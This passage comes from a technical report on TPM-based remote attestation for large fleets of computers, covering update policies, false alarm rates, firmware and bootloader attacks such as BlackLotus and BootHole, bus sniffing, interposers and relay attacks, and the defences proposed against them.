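The remedy in the case study was to generate the runtime policy dynamically, so that the list of accepted hashes changes along with the software. An operator could, for example, hash the files in each update before any machine installs it. Sasaki and colleagues write that such policies mitigate the problems but that verification still relies on continuous online monitoring. This is a serious limitation for a ship or a remote base that loses its connection for days. A policy also cannot expose a file if IMA never adds an entry for it, so the remedy probably works better against false alarms than against the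 gaps in the table.

Ozga and colleagues instead proposed placing a trusted server between the machines and the public software repositories. It processes each package so that the update no longer looks like tampering to the verifier. Some operators sign every file instead, which lets a verifier accept any file with a valid signature, much as Secure Boot does. Debian's packaging tools did not support this well in 2026, so an operator might have to copy the packages, add the signatures and distribute the altered versions. In all of these arrangements, whoever prepares the updates can get software approved across the fleet, so an intruder would gain more by attacking the server that prepares them than by attacking one laptop.

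### False alarms among 100,000 machines

A verifier that catches every intruder is still unusable if it fails too many healthy machines, so the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Even a false alarm rate that looks small can be too high for a large fleet.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator attests 100,000 machines, an analyst needs 15 minutes to clear each false alarm, and intruders tamper with ten machines in a year, all of which the verifier detects.

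| Healthy machines that fail each day | False alarms a day | Analysts' hours a day | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 250 | 36,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 365 |

At a failure rate of one in a thousand, three analysts would spend nearly all day investigating alarms. They would see a real intrusion only about once every five weeks, so they would soon expect every alarm to be false.

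False alarms tend to arrive together after an update, so an analyst can group them by hash. If 3,000 machines fail on the same new file, and the file matches the distributor's official release, one investigation clears that file for all of them. The analyst should still check whether any of those machines also failed on something else, because an intruder's changes could go unnoticed among so many failures. Grouping would not catch a malicious file that came through the official update channel, since it would look like any other update.

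### Layered attestation

IMA and the TPM can show which files a machine loaded, but some checks need other tools, such as one that inspects the kernel's memory for signs of tampering. NSA has supported research on combining such tools since at least 2011, when Coker, Guttman, NSA's Peter Loscocco and colleagues published *Principles of remote attestation*. They argued that evidence should be fresh and comprehensive, that owners should be able to limit what their machines disclose, that each claim should have an explicit meaning, and that the mechanism producing the evidence must itself be trustworthy.

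He also contributed to Maat, a framework that implements these ideas in software. Pendergrass, Helble and colleagues (2017) argue in *Maat* that each computer needs one central service to select, collect and evaluate measurements. Otherwise every security product brings its own measuring tool, which duplicates work and gives an attacker more privileged software to exploit.

When a machine has several measuring tools, the order in which they run matters. Suppose one tool checks the kernel and another checks an application, relying on the kernel to read files accurately. If the application check runs two seconds before the kernel check, an intruder who has corrupted the kernel can falsify the first check, then restore the kernel in time to pass the second. If the order is reversed, the intruder has only the two seconds between the checks to corrupt the kernel. *Principles of Layered Attestation*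 (2016), research that Loscocco suggested and guided, develops general rules for ordering checks so that an attacker has to reach a deeper layer or act in a short time.

A recent project applies this to a *cross-domain system*, which passes data between networks of different classifications. *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System* (Alexander, 2025) describes a design in which the machine starts a small attestation manager whose signing key works only if the TPM's measurements show the right software in a good state. The manager then calls a tool that measures the Linux kernel, checks the access rules that the kernel enforces, and examines the application. The appraiser judges both the application's behaviour and the trustworthiness of the infrastructure that measured it (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2025, *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*).

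Writing and maintaining a separate check for each program suits a cross-domain system because the machine has one job, and a leak through it could expose secret material. An ordinary office laptop runs hundreds of programs that change often, so the same approach would take far more work there.

### The missing product in 2026

In November 2024, NSA found that no finished product combined all the needed parts. Keylime was already in use, and it enrols machines, checks quotes and reports failures, but operators have to supply the accepted hashes themselves and connect its results to their own access controls.

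Most of this seems to hold two years later. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, by Sturmann and Peters (2025) of Red Hat, still lists accessible ways to generate policies, understandable results and methods for handling updates among the things operators need. Support from Linux distributors is also partial. For example, SUSE supplies only Keylime's agent for SUSE Linux Micro, so customers have to get the verifier and registrar elsewhere. Wegscheider and colleagues found limited adoption of hardware-based attestation in zero-trust networks, which check every access request instead of trusting anyone inside the network. They also found significant gaps in connecting attestation results to identity and access management systems.

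The prototypes described above show that a verdict can change a machine's permissions in seconds, so connecting the two now looks like ordinary engineering. The shortage of published reference values is harder for an agency to solve, because vendors have to supply them. An agency with one model of server and its own software build could assemble a complete system today. For a department with thousands of models, NSA's statement probably remains accurate.

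### Operators that attest at scale

Cloud providers have gone furthest with fleet attestation. IBM uses Keylime in production on IBM Cloud, and Keylime (2022) described the deployment as impressive in scale and still growing, but did not give the number of servers. *Keylime Provides Root-of-Trust at Scale*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, reports that the system's developers were seeing more significant deployments. Microsoft checks TPM evidence from Azure's servers before letting them handle customers' work. In 2017, Google presented its own security chip, Titan, which checks a server's first firmware and gives the server a cryptographic identity.

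Companies' management of their own laptops is the closest commercial equivalent to running attestation on an agency's laptops. Microsoft introduced Device Health Attestation with Windows 10 in 2015. A company's management server can use it to check whether a laptop started with Secure Boot and BitLocker on, and can refuse access to email if it did not. The report describes the last start-up, so an employee who turns BitLocker on after a refusal may have to restart before the laptop passes. Many organisations still rely on what the operating system reports about itself, and Wegscheider and colleagues warn that a compromised system can falsely report that it is healthy.

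The most visible users of attestation are makers of online games. Some cheating software loads before the game's protections or hides inside the kernel, so publishers want evidence of how a player's computer started. In 2021 Riot Games began requiring a version 2.0 TPM and Secure Boot for *Valorant* on Windows 11. Activision set the same requirement for PC players of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025, and checks the evidence remotely through Microsoft's attestation service. A TPM's permanent identity also makes it harder for a banned player to return under a new name on the same computer.

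Cloud providers, game publishers and device managers mostly avoid the problem of reference values. A cloud provider chooses its servers, controls their software and decides when to update it, so it can calculate the new measurements before each update. Game publishers and device managers cannot know every PC's firmware, so they check a few properties, such as whether Secure Boot was on, and rely on Microsoft and the PC makers to decide which software may start. These checks provide much weaker evidence than a full list of hashes would, but they still work after routine updates.

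Commercial operators can also tolerate rejecting a healthy machine by mistake. A cloud provider moves the work to another server. A game publisher loses some goodwill, and the player spends an evening adjusting firmware settings. On a military network, the same mistake disrupts the mission. The commercial practice therefore transfers most easily to an agency's data centres, where spare servers and standard software are common, and less easily to laptops in the field.

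## Guarding against firmware that reports falsely

Remote attestation depends on the first code that a machine runs, because the TPM stores whatever measurement that code supplies. An intruder who has replaced this code can make it send the hash of the clean firmware instead of its own. The verifier then receives a valid signature, the right nonce and a log that replays correctly. Comparing the false measurement with the published reference value would not expose the intruder, because the two match.

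Attestation can miss a compromised machine for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

- *The record is false.* The registers hold measurements of code that the machine did not run.
- *The record is incomplete.* The measurements are true, but the attack is in something that nobody measured. Similarly, a boot record that ends at the operating system cannot show which AI model a server runs.
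- *The record is unread.* The registers and log show the attack, but nobody compares them with reference values.

### A 51-byte patch to the first code

In 2013, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, made an ordinary business laptop, the Dell Latitude E6400, send false measurements to its TPM. *BIOS Chronomancy*, by Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, describes a 51-byte patch to the code that takes the laptop's first measurements. The patched code, called a "tick", sent the TPM the measurement of a clean BIOS even though the BIOS had changed. A second piece of demonstration malware, the "flea", survived attempts to overwrite the firmware with a clean image, so reinstalling the BIOS would not have removed it.

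Xeno Kovah, a member of the team, told AFCEA that "an attacker who exists in the BIOS can just replay clean measurements". The laptop's design met neither the Trusted Computing Group's requirements for PCs nor NIST's draft SP 800-155. Other makers' computers had the same problem, since every root of trust for measurement that the team had seen was in rewritable firmware.

An intruder still had to get the patch into the firmware chip. *Defeating Signed BIOS Enforcement*, by Kallenberg, Butterworth and colleagues, explains that Intel's chipsets have registers that block writing to the chip, but the BIOS must set them correctly each time the computer powers on. The maker must also write a secure update routine. A mistake in either can let software on the computer rewrite the firmware without anyone touching the machine. The team found an exploitable flaw in Dell's BIOS, which Dell fixed in July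 2013, according to *Into the Unknown* (2014). At the time, no public tool could confirm that a maker had set the protections properly, so the team wrote one.

MITRE used timing to detect the false record. The first code to run computes a checksum over itself, designed so that any altered version must do extra work in every round. The TPM supplies the timestamps. Suppose a round takes 100 nanoseconds for unaltered code and 105 for altered code. After a million rounds, the unaltered code finishes in 0.100 seconds and the altered code in 0.105, a difference the verifier can detect. The team showed that this worked in a real vendor's BIOS. However, the verifier must know the unaltered code's time for each model, so somebody has to supply another reference value.

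Computer makers mostly moved the first check into the processor instead, so owners could get it only by buying new computers. An agency that replaces a fifth of its machines each year would need five years to switch completely, even if it ordered only protected models from the start.

### A TPM that woke with empty registers

An intruder can also falsify the record without changing the firmware. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) disproved the assumption that a TPM's start-up registers reset only when the computer restarts. In the paper's scenario, the attacker already has full control of the operating system and wants to hide a modified bootloader and kernel from a remote verifier.

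In deep sleep, a computer cuts power to most of its parts, including the TPM. The operating system is supposed to have the TPM save its registers first, and the firmware has the TPM restore them when the computer wakes. A compromised operating system can skip the save. The TPM 2.0 specification called for "corrective action" when there was nothing to restore, but did not clearly define it. On the machines that Han and colleagues tested, the TPM could start again with fresh registers, and an intruder could refill them with the measurements of an untampered start-up.

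Of the eleven configurations tested, all six with TPM 2.0, from Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and ASUS, allowed the reset, while none of the five with TPM 1.2 did. Four of those five entered a failure mode, which a verifier can recognise, and the other kept its registers through sleep. One Dell desktop, tested with the same firmware and both kinds of TPM, was vulnerable only with version 2.0, which NSA now recommends.

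On one Gigabyte board the reset worked but the forgery failed, because of an unrelated fault. The firmware logged events that it had not sent to the TPM, so replaying the log gave the wrong values. A verifier would have rejected that board even if no one had tampered with it.

The counters in a quote help only a little against this attack. They should show that the TPM started afresh, but they would show the same after an ordinary restart. To tell the two apart, the verifier would need independent evidence that the computer had only slept, and a compromised operating system is a poor source of that evidence.

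The flaw was slow to fix because every board maker had to change its own firmware. In its public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE attributes the problem (*CVE-2018-6622*) to a "realistic interpretation of an obscure portion" of the specification. Intel and Dell were preparing patches when Han and colleagues published. Two weeks later, Loeb (2018) reported in *Exploitable Flaws Found in Trusted Platform Module 2.0* that none had appeared. In the meantime, owners could disable deep sleep in the firmware settings of some machines. *Napper*, a checking tool from the same research, covers Intel's firmware TPM as well as discrete chips, so an agency can test each model instead of relying on vendors' announcements.

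### Signed bootloaders with known flaws

Firmware that reports accurately can still let an attack through if the bootloader it measures is genuine but flawed. In July 2020, Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the usual Linux bootloader. Although GRUB2 had a valid signature, its configuration file was unsigned because it differs from machine to machine. An intruder with administrator rights could alter the file to make GRUB2 run the intruder's code before the operating system started.

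The firmware would have measured the genuine GRUB2, so PCR 4 would not have changed. Versions of GRUB2 that measure the files they read would have recorded the altered configuration in a later register. That register also changes whenever an administrator installs a new kernel, so a change there is harder to interpret than a change in the firmware's registers.

GRUB2's developers fixed the flaw quickly, but the old versions still had valid signatures, so an intruder could install one on an updated machine. Red Hat's first corrected packages left some computers unable to start. According to the documentation of shim, a small signed program that starts GRUB2 on most Linux machines, revoking the old versions after BootHole added 150 hashes and three certificates to the firmware's list of forbidden software, taking up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available. Three such incidents would nearly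 fill the list. Shim's developers responded by giving each component a version number, so that one short entry can revoke every older version.

BlackLotus shows how long attackers can keep exploiting a flaw in signed software after it is fixed. It is a Windows *bootkit*, malware that starts before the operating system. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed the flaw that BlackLotus exploits. By October 2022, a seller was offering the malware on hacking forums for $5,000. According to ESET, it worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers with Secure Boot on. It carried copies of older Microsoft files that still had valid signatures. The seller claimed that nobody could revoke these files because hundreds of bootloaders in use had the same flaw. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) judged the claim true, 14 months after the fix. In May 2023, Microsoft released its first revocations for the flaw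 but left them off by default because they could also stop older recovery disks from starting.

An intruder needs privileged or physical access to install BlackLotus, and uses it to stay on a machine and avoid detection. BlackLotus turns off Microsoft's antivirus software and BitLocker. Microsoft still found it in the measured boot logs, which Windows saves to disk as one file per start-up. Comparing the logs from before and after an infection reveals two additional boot programs.

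A more recent flaw, CVE-2024-7344, became public in January 2025. It was in a Microsoft-signed start-up program that several companies shipped with their system recovery software. The program loaded further code by its own method instead of the firmware's standard function, which checks signatures and records hashes. Microsoft revoked the affected versions the same month.

The table shows how two kinds of verifier would probably have judged a machine in each case.

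| Case | A verifier that checks only whether Secure Boot was on | A verifier that compares the logged hashes of boot programs with an approved list |
|---|---|---|
| BootHole | Approves | Approves, unless it also judges GRUB2's configuration |
| BlackLotus | Approves | Rejects, because of the extra boot programs |
| CVE-2024-7344 | Approves | Rejects, unless the agency had approved the recovery program |

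The record is incomplete for BootHole and CVE-2024-7344 because it includes a genuine program but not everything that program went on to run. An agency that used and had approved the recovery software affected by CVE-2024-7344 would have had no warning. For BlackLotus the record is sufficient, so detection depends on whether anyone reads it. The checks that suit game publishers and device managers mostly concern Secure Boot and would have missed all three.

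There is little sign that anyone was reading the log. ESET began its investigation after its security software detected a program that BlackLotus runs once Windows has started. The security company Binarly noted that replaced bootloaders leave very visible traces, which attackers who want to stay hidden usually avoid. The makers of BlackLotus had it turn off BitLocker, which can refuse to unlock a disk after the start-up has changed, but left the entries in the log. They apparently expected a local check of the start-up but not a remote one.

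Kovah, Butterworth and colleagues at MITRE had already conceded in *Copernicus 2* (2014) that malware like the tick could hide from their firmware-checking tool. They released it anyway, because malware makers may not bother to hide their code if they expect no inspection, and inspection forces them to spend time developing ways to hide it. The same argument favours collecting quotes even from machines where an expert could forge the first code that runs, though it weakens as attestation spreads and gives attackers a reason to prepare for it.

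### When a signing key leaks

An intruder can misuse a genuine signature through a flawed bootloader, or create new signatures with a stolen signing key. In 2023, criminals published files they had stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. According to Binarly, the files included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first firmware before it runs.

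Boot Guard checks the maker's key against a hash that the maker burns permanently into the chipset. MSI could not replace that hash in computers it had already sold, so the only full remedy was new hardware. An intruder would still need a way to write to the firmware chip to use the keys.

The record may still be accurate despite the leak, because Boot Guard can also have a module signed by Intel measure the first firmware before any of the maker's code runs. If MSI had turned this function on, a forged first block would pass the signature check but leave a different value in PCR 0. Otherwise, the forged code would make the first measurement itself and could record a false value, as MITRE's tick did.

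In 2024, Binarly disclosed another case, which it named PKfail. Hundreds of computer models from several makers had shipped with a test key as their platform key, which controls all other Secure Boot settings. The firmware company AMI had created the test key for development, and its private half had leaked. Anyone with the private half could add their own certificate to the accepted list on those machines, and Secure Boot would then accept their bootloader.

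The name on the test certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Firmware lists this certificate in the event log with the other Secure Boot keys, so the warning was in the log of every affected computer with a working TPM. As with the 2011 keys, an agency could have found the problem by searching its logs, in this case years before the disclosure. To fix it, each computer maker had to issue a firmware update with a new key, and each owner had to install it.

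### What the defences leave to trust

Designers have tried to reduce the amount of code that must be trusted to measure accurately. Each defence protects some of the code that earlier attacks exploited, but requires trust in something else instead.

Boot Guard and similar features put the first check in the processor, out of reach of malware that can rewrite the firmware chip, so a patch like the tick would fail the check. The owner then relies on the processor's maker and on the computer maker's signing key and choice of settings. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, a page from a guide to firmware security, says that roots of trust in processor microcode protect only a limited part of the machine. Many customers therefore add a separate chip as the root of trust, which has its own firmware and signing keys.

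A *dynamic root of trust* starts the separate chain of measurements in PCRs 17 to 22. A special processor instruction stops other activity, checks a small module signed by the processor's maker, and measures the software that takes over. The chain then no longer depends on accurate measurements from the BIOS, the add-in cards' drivers or the bootloader. In principle, this would defeat both the tick and BlackLotus.

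However, the software that the instruction starts can have its own flaws. Han and colleagues found one in tboot, an open-source program that uses Intel's version of the instruction. Tboot's code was measured, but a few writable variables that directed its behaviour were not, so an intruder who changed them before the computer slept could forge the registers when it woke. The flaw did not depend on the TPM version, although few of the test machines could run tboot. Han and colleagues wrote a fix and sent it to the project, while the sleep flaw needed a separate firmware patch for each model.

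Han and colleagues also cite Wojtczuk and Rutkowska, who broke Intel's scheme through System Management Mode, a processor mode with more privileges than the operating system. The BIOS supplies this mode's code, which the dynamic launch did not measure, so the owner still had to trust part of the BIOS.

The remaining defence protects the firmware chip and repairs it after an attack. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, NIST's SP 800-193, Regenscheid (2018) sets out the principles that a machine should protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover by restoring a sound copy. The guidelines cover far more than the BIOS. A computer may have tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, as Regenscheid (2017) notes in the draft, and an implant in a network card or disk may never appear in the PCRs.

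*Signed Recovery*, a page of the same firmware guide, lists signed updates and Intel's BIOS Guard under the principle of protection, and Boot Guard under detection. A vendor may meet only some of the requirements in SP 800-193. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* distinguishes three grades: protected, recoverable and resilient, where resilient means combining protection with detection and recovery. A buyer who writes only "SP 800-193" into a contract may therefore receive less than expected.

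Recovery is especially useful against malware like MITRE's flea, which survived a clean reinstallation because the infected firmware controlled the update. A separate chip can restore the firmware before the main processor starts, so the infected code plays no part in the restoration. The owner then depends on the stored copy, which may contain flaws that a later update fixed.

Like sealing, all of this happens inside the machine and gives nobody else evidence of what the machine booted. Attestation would supply that evidence, which is more reliable when the firmware keeps its own code intact.

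### Flaws below the firmware in 2025 and 2026

Moving the first check into the processor works only if the processor is sound. Processors run on *microcode*, low-level instructions that their makers can correct by issuing signed patches. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash function when checking these signatures. The maker signs the hash of a patch, so the signature is also valid for any other patch with the same hash. In the toy hash from earlier, a fresh register ends at 25 whether the measurement is 5 or 96, so a signature on 25 would be valid for both files.

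An intruder with administrator control of a server could use the flaw to load malicious microcode. The main concern was the effect on AMD's protection for cloud customers' virtual machines, a kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a region of a processor from the machine's operator. According to Google's advisory, Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. Each operator then had to install the fix, and its customers needed to check that it had done so.

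In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors, according to Unmitigated Risk. The key belongs to SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, and is stored in hardware fuses. Intel cannot patch it, just as MSI could not replace its key hash, so a verifier can only stop relying on SGX evidence from these processors.

Someone also has to remove flawed processors from the trusted list promptly. According to Unmitigated Risk, the 2022 SGX.Fail research found platforms that still counted as trusted months after their flaws were disclosed. Their evidence passed because the rules for judging it were out of date. A verifier can reduce the delay by raising its minimum microcode and firmware versions after each disclosure, but an agency has to decide how many days to allow between a vendor's patch and the new minimum.

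## Guarding against someone who holds the machine

A laptop thief or the owner of a data centre can open a computer's case and reach the wires between the processor and the TPM. In 2021, consultants read a disk key off those wires. The TPM had worked as specified, releasing the key because the computer started normally. Press accounts tend to describe any successful attack on these wires as a defeat of the TPM, as Schneier on Security did in *Defeating Microsoft's Trusted Platform Module* (2021).

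Reading the wires breaks sealing because a sealed secret has to leave the TPM before the processor can use it. It does not by itself break attestation, because the private half of the attestation key (AK) never leaves the TPM. A listener sees measurements go in and signed quotes come out, and neither lets him sign a false quote. To make a verifier accept one, he would have to

- change the measurements on their way to the TPM,
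- reset the TPM while the computer keeps running, then refill its registers,
- pass the verifier's challenge to a different, honest machine, or
- extract the AK.

Someone who has the disk key can still undermine attestation indirectly by altering files on the disk, because a boot record that ends at the kernel won't show the change. The next quote would be genuine, but a verifier would be wrong to take it as evidence about the whole system.

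### Reading the wires, 2005 to 2024

In *Analyzing trusted platform communication* (2005), Kursawe, Schellekens and Preneel used a laboratory instrument to record the digital signals to and from a TPM in an IBM desktop. They chose that model because its TPM sat on a small separate board, where the signals were easy to reach. They saw the firmware send its measurements at start-up. They had not yet taken a key from any application, but they concluded that the chip was reasonably tamper-resistant and its connection to the computer was not.

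By 2019 the equipment for extracting a key from a TPM was cheap. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes recovering BitLocker's volume master key with a programmable circuit board that cost about 40 New Zealand dollars and code that the company published. The attack worked on an HP laptop board with a version 1.2 TPM and on a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with version 2.0, whose drive was then decrypted. Opening the Surface wrecked its already faulty screen, so an owner would probably have noticed. Microsoft replied that there was "nothing new or novel" in the finding and that BitLocker's default configuration did not cover such attacks.

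Later work made the attack faster. Nurmi (2020) captured the traffic of a Dell Latitude E5470 in under a minute once the case was open and automated the rest, so the attack took only a few minutes with the laptop. In 2021 a client gave the security consultancy Dolos Group a new Lenovo laptop with the client's standard protections and no credentials. Secure Boot was on, the firmware had a password, and the USB ports were locked. The consultants, quoted in *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* (2021), said that an attacker with the equipment ready could finish in less than 30 minutes without soldering. The consultants then ran an altered copy of the disk as a virtual machine, which connected automatically to the client's virtual private network (VPN), and used that connection to attack the internal network.

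Attestation could have helped at that last step. The copy had no access to the original TPM, so a VPN server that required a quote from the laptop's registered AK would have rejected it, unless the attackers also relayed the challenge to the real laptop. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* recommends such a check before any machine joins the VPN.

In November 2024, the security company NVISO repeated the attack on a Dell Latitude E5470 running Windows 11, using an instrument that cost about €300. It picked this older model as representative of most corporate laptops with a discrete TPM. NVISO estimated that an attacker would seldom need more than a few hours.

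Dell argued in February 2024 that such attacks don't scale, because each one needs a skilled attacker and a technique made for one model, and PC designs change often. That is reasonable, but NVISO and Nurmi attacked the same model four years apart, so a published technique can stay useful for as long as organisations keep the laptops.

### Why encryption on the wires was not the default

The TPM specification has long allowed software to protect secrets on the wires by opening an encrypted *session* with the TPM. The software picks a random value and encrypts it with a public key belonging to the TPM, and both sides derive a shared session key from that value. The TPM can then encrypt a secret before sending it. Ubuntu uses encrypted sessions for its disk encryption, according to Dell, but NVISO wrote in late 2024 that Microsoft had not implemented them in BitLocker.

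Part of the explanation is that Microsoft treated the attack as out of scope and had told worried customers since 2008 to require something from the user at start-up. Encryption also protects less than it seems to, because the software has to get the TPM's public key over the same wires, where an attached device could substitute its own. The software can prevent this by checking the key against the endorsement key (EK) certificate, but this requires the TPM maker's certificates and trustworthy firmware to do the checking.

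Session encryption also does not help if the attacker removes the TPM. He can connect it to his own computer and send it the measurements of a normal start, which are not secret. He can then open an encrypted session and request the disk key. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* concludes that session encryption is useful only together with something the machine does not contain.

The TPM can require a PIN before releasing the key and limit the number of guesses, so a stolen laptop is of little use to someone who doesn't know the PIN. NSA advises Defense Department offices to use BitLocker with a PIN until bus encryption becomes widely available.

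The drawback of a PIN is that the computer cannot restart unattended. That is tolerable on a laptop, but a server that restarts after a nightly update would wait until somebody typed the PIN. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* suggests that a server should instead obtain its disk key from an attestation service, which can refuse a stolen machine. The TPM then has no disk key to release, so an attacker gains much less by reading the wires at start-up and would have to forge a quote.

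A PIN also gives no protection against the person who knows it. Nurmi pointed out that a user can record the key while entering his own PIN, then alter the disk to give himself administrator rights. In early 2024 a client asked the Swiss security company SCRT to play a rogue employee. According to SCRT's *Privilege escalation through TPM Sniffing when BitLocker PIN is enabled* (2024), the testers expected to read the volume master key directly, as they would on a laptop without a PIN. They found unfamiliar traffic instead and had to work out how BitLocker combines the TPM with the PIN, but the PIN did not stop the attack.

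### What Linux and the standards body changed

Linux went further than Windows in 2024, when version 6.10 added encryption and integrity protection for the kernel's own traffic with the TPM, according to Phoronix's *Linux 6.10 Adding TPM Bus Encryption & Integrity Protection*. The kernel authenticates all its TPM operations and encrypts those that carry secrets or random numbers, according to the kernel documentation's *TPM Security*.

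The kernel cannot fully protect its first exchange with the TPM. According to a comment in its source code, reproduced on codebrowser.dev, a device on the wires could answer with its own key and read everything that follows. The kernel's documentation therefore describes how a program can check the key it received against the TPM's EK certificate once the system is running. The scheme also cannot cover the whole record, because the firmware sends its measurements before Linux starts.

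A patch of August 2025, archived on Patchew, proposed turning the protection off by default. Some TPMs did not support it, which broke software on those machines, and one bug report described a start-up delay of around 200 percent from the extra cryptographic work. NSA's condition for dropping the PIN was that bus encryption be widely available, and a feature that many Linux users would have to switch on themselves hardly meets it.

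The Trusted Computing Group has published guidance on both kinds of attack. Its guidance against passive reading relies on the existing sessions. To stop someone who moves the TPM to another computer, the group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) proposes a *host secret*, a value unique to each computer that only that computer's trusted software can use. The firmware proves to the TPM at every start that it has the secret, and the TPM releases a sealed key only after this proof succeeds, which it won't on a different board. The host secret replaces the PIN, so the user doesn't have to type one, but it needs protected storage in the processor or another component.

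### Resetting the TPM on its own

Kursawe and colleagues predicted in 2005 that an attacker who made the TPM reset as if the computer were restarting could replace its record of the start-up with one of his choice. In 2007 Bernhard Kauer, in *OSLO*, and Evan Sparks, in *A Security Assessment of Trusted Platform Modules*, independently showed that this worked on version 1.1 TPMs. Han and colleagues later achieved a similar reset through sleep mode, without opening the case.

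The reset defeats both sealing and attestation, because the TPM is genuine and its registers hold the approved values. As with the sleep flaw, the attack doesn't show in the quote's counters.

Kauer's remedy was the dynamic root of trust. In TPM 1.2 and later, the registers used for a dynamic launch are set to all ones when the TPM resets, and only a special processor instruction sets them to zero before measuring. A bare reset therefore leaves a value that no approved launch could produce. But the TPM recognises the instruction by markings the processor adds to its bus traffic, and Kursawe and colleagues had warned that someone able to copy such markings could give any command special privileges. To defeat a dynamic launch, an attacker therefore has to imitate the processor rather than just send one signal.

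### Sending the question to an honest machine

Bryan Parno described and named the *cuckoo attack* in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008). A compromised computer forwards the verifier's challenge to a second computer with a genuine TPM and clean software. The second computer signs a quote that accurately reports its own software, and the first returns the quote as its own. The attack requires no physical tampering, but the attacker must control the first computer's software and have a second computer that will respond to the challenge.

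The quote passes every cryptographic check, but the TPM that signed it is not inside the machine the verifier is dealing with. Certificates from TPM makers do not help, because the second TPM is also genuine. Parno considered ways to give the user a trustworthy copy of the local TPM's key, such as a label on the case that a phone can read.

An agency has an easier remedy than an individual. If it enrolled each laptop on delivery, it knows which attestation key belongs to laptop 4,071 and rejects any quote for that laptop from another TPM. The attacker would then have to use the chip-moving attack, putting laptop 4,071's own TPM into a healthy machine. A service that accepts any TPM with a valid manufacturer's certificate lacks this protection.

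Suppose such a service asks a company to attest 100 servers, and the company runs approved software on only 90 of them. The other 10 can forward their challenges to approved servers, which create second AKs to answer them, so the service receives 100 valid quotes. If the service records the EK behind each AK, it will find only 90 different EKs. A privacy certificate authority that hides the EKs would prevent the service from detecting the deception, unless the authority limits how many AKs it certifies for each TPM.

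A verifier can also ask for a quote that covers the key securing the network connection, so that the machine at the other end must hold both that key and the TPM that signed the quote. This defence fails if an administrator of the healthy machine can have its TPM use the AK to sign any data he likes alongside the register values, because he can then include the compromised machine's connection key and the relay works again.

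### Changing what the TPM hears

An *interposer* is a device on the wires that can read and change traffic. In 2018 Jeremy Boone of the security company NCC Group presented *TPM Genie*, a small interposer that could replace measurements on their way to the TPM. It could also tamper with the random numbers the TPM supplied and send malformed answers that exploited flaws in the computer's TPM software.

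In the toy version of the extend rule, the register stands at 25 after the driver. A good bootloader with measurement 8 takes it to 58, while a malicious one with measurement 20 would take it to 49. If the interposer replaces the 20 with an 8 in transit, the register reaches 58 and the malicious bootloader looks approved. Adding measurements does not help the attacker. An extra measurement of 4 after the 58 moves the register to 36, which is not on the verifier's list.

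Developers disagreed about how much this mattered. When James Bottomley proposed what became the Linux protections, in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, Jarkko Sakkinen of Intel was sceptical and thought it more important to check the TPM's answers for malformed data (Sakkinen, 2018). He wrote that an attacker would have to open the machine, which leaves marks on a laptop and is hardly feasible in a data centre with armed guards. In the same discussion, a participant argued that if the registers depend on a trustworthy circuit board anyway, the board might as well be trusted to deliver the measurements. The reply was that the next generation of interposers would reportedly rely more on software.

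The Trusted Computing Group now takes the threat more seriously. A 2022 OSFC talk, *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, said that less than $30 of equipment could compromise TPMs on modern servers, and that modular server designs made such attacks easier. The group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) adds that some systems already have programmable chips between the processor and the TPM. An intruder who gained remote control of one might not need physical access. The guidance also considers it reasonable to assume that a motivated adversary will reach the hardware at some point in its supply chain. Sakkinen's guards work for the data centre's owner, so they don't help a verifier who distrusts the owner.

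The group's proposed defence gives the processor an identity of its own:

1. A small root of trust inside the processor measures the first firmware. It derives a signing key from a built-in secret and that measurement, so different firmware gets a different key.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's public key and records it in the processor's root of trust. The processor's certificates then show which TPM it was talking to.
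3. The firmware opens an authenticated session with the TPM and sends later measurements through it. If a command goes missing, the firmware makes the processor's key unusable until the next restart.
4. Early firmware creates a marker in the TPM that disappears if the TPM resets, and that only early firmware can create again.
5. The verifier checks the certificates of both chips and decides whether this processor belongs with this TPM.

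Each step counters an attack described above. The second exposes a swapped TPM, the third a dropped measurement, and the fourth a separate reset. The verifier also needs evidence that measurements travelled through the session, because a register value doesn't show how it got there. For the same reason, the draft would have verifiers judge firmware by measurements held in the processor, or by values whose protected route they can check, instead of relying on PCR values. Attestation would no longer use the TPM for its main purpose so far, though the TPM would keep its other functions.

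This was a draft for public comment in May 2026, and it carried a warning not to design products from it. It needs processors with a suitable root of trust, so most computers already in service could not adopt it. It does not address start-up time, which could limit its use in laptops. It also leaves open how secrets tied to the processor's key survive a legitimate firmware update. The threat model excludes attacks on the processor's memory, false bus markings of the kind Kursawe and colleagues described, and attacks that involve opening the chips.

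### Taking the key out of the chip

An attacker gains the most by extracting the key, because he can then sign quotes without the machine. In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a specialist in chip security, announced that he had opened an Infineon chip used in TPMs and read its protected contents. The work took him about six months and required laboratory equipment. Infineon said that it had known such an attack was possible and that the risk was limited because the attack took so much skill. That answer is sound for an office worried about laptop thieves, but a government that wanted a particular key could afford the laboratory.

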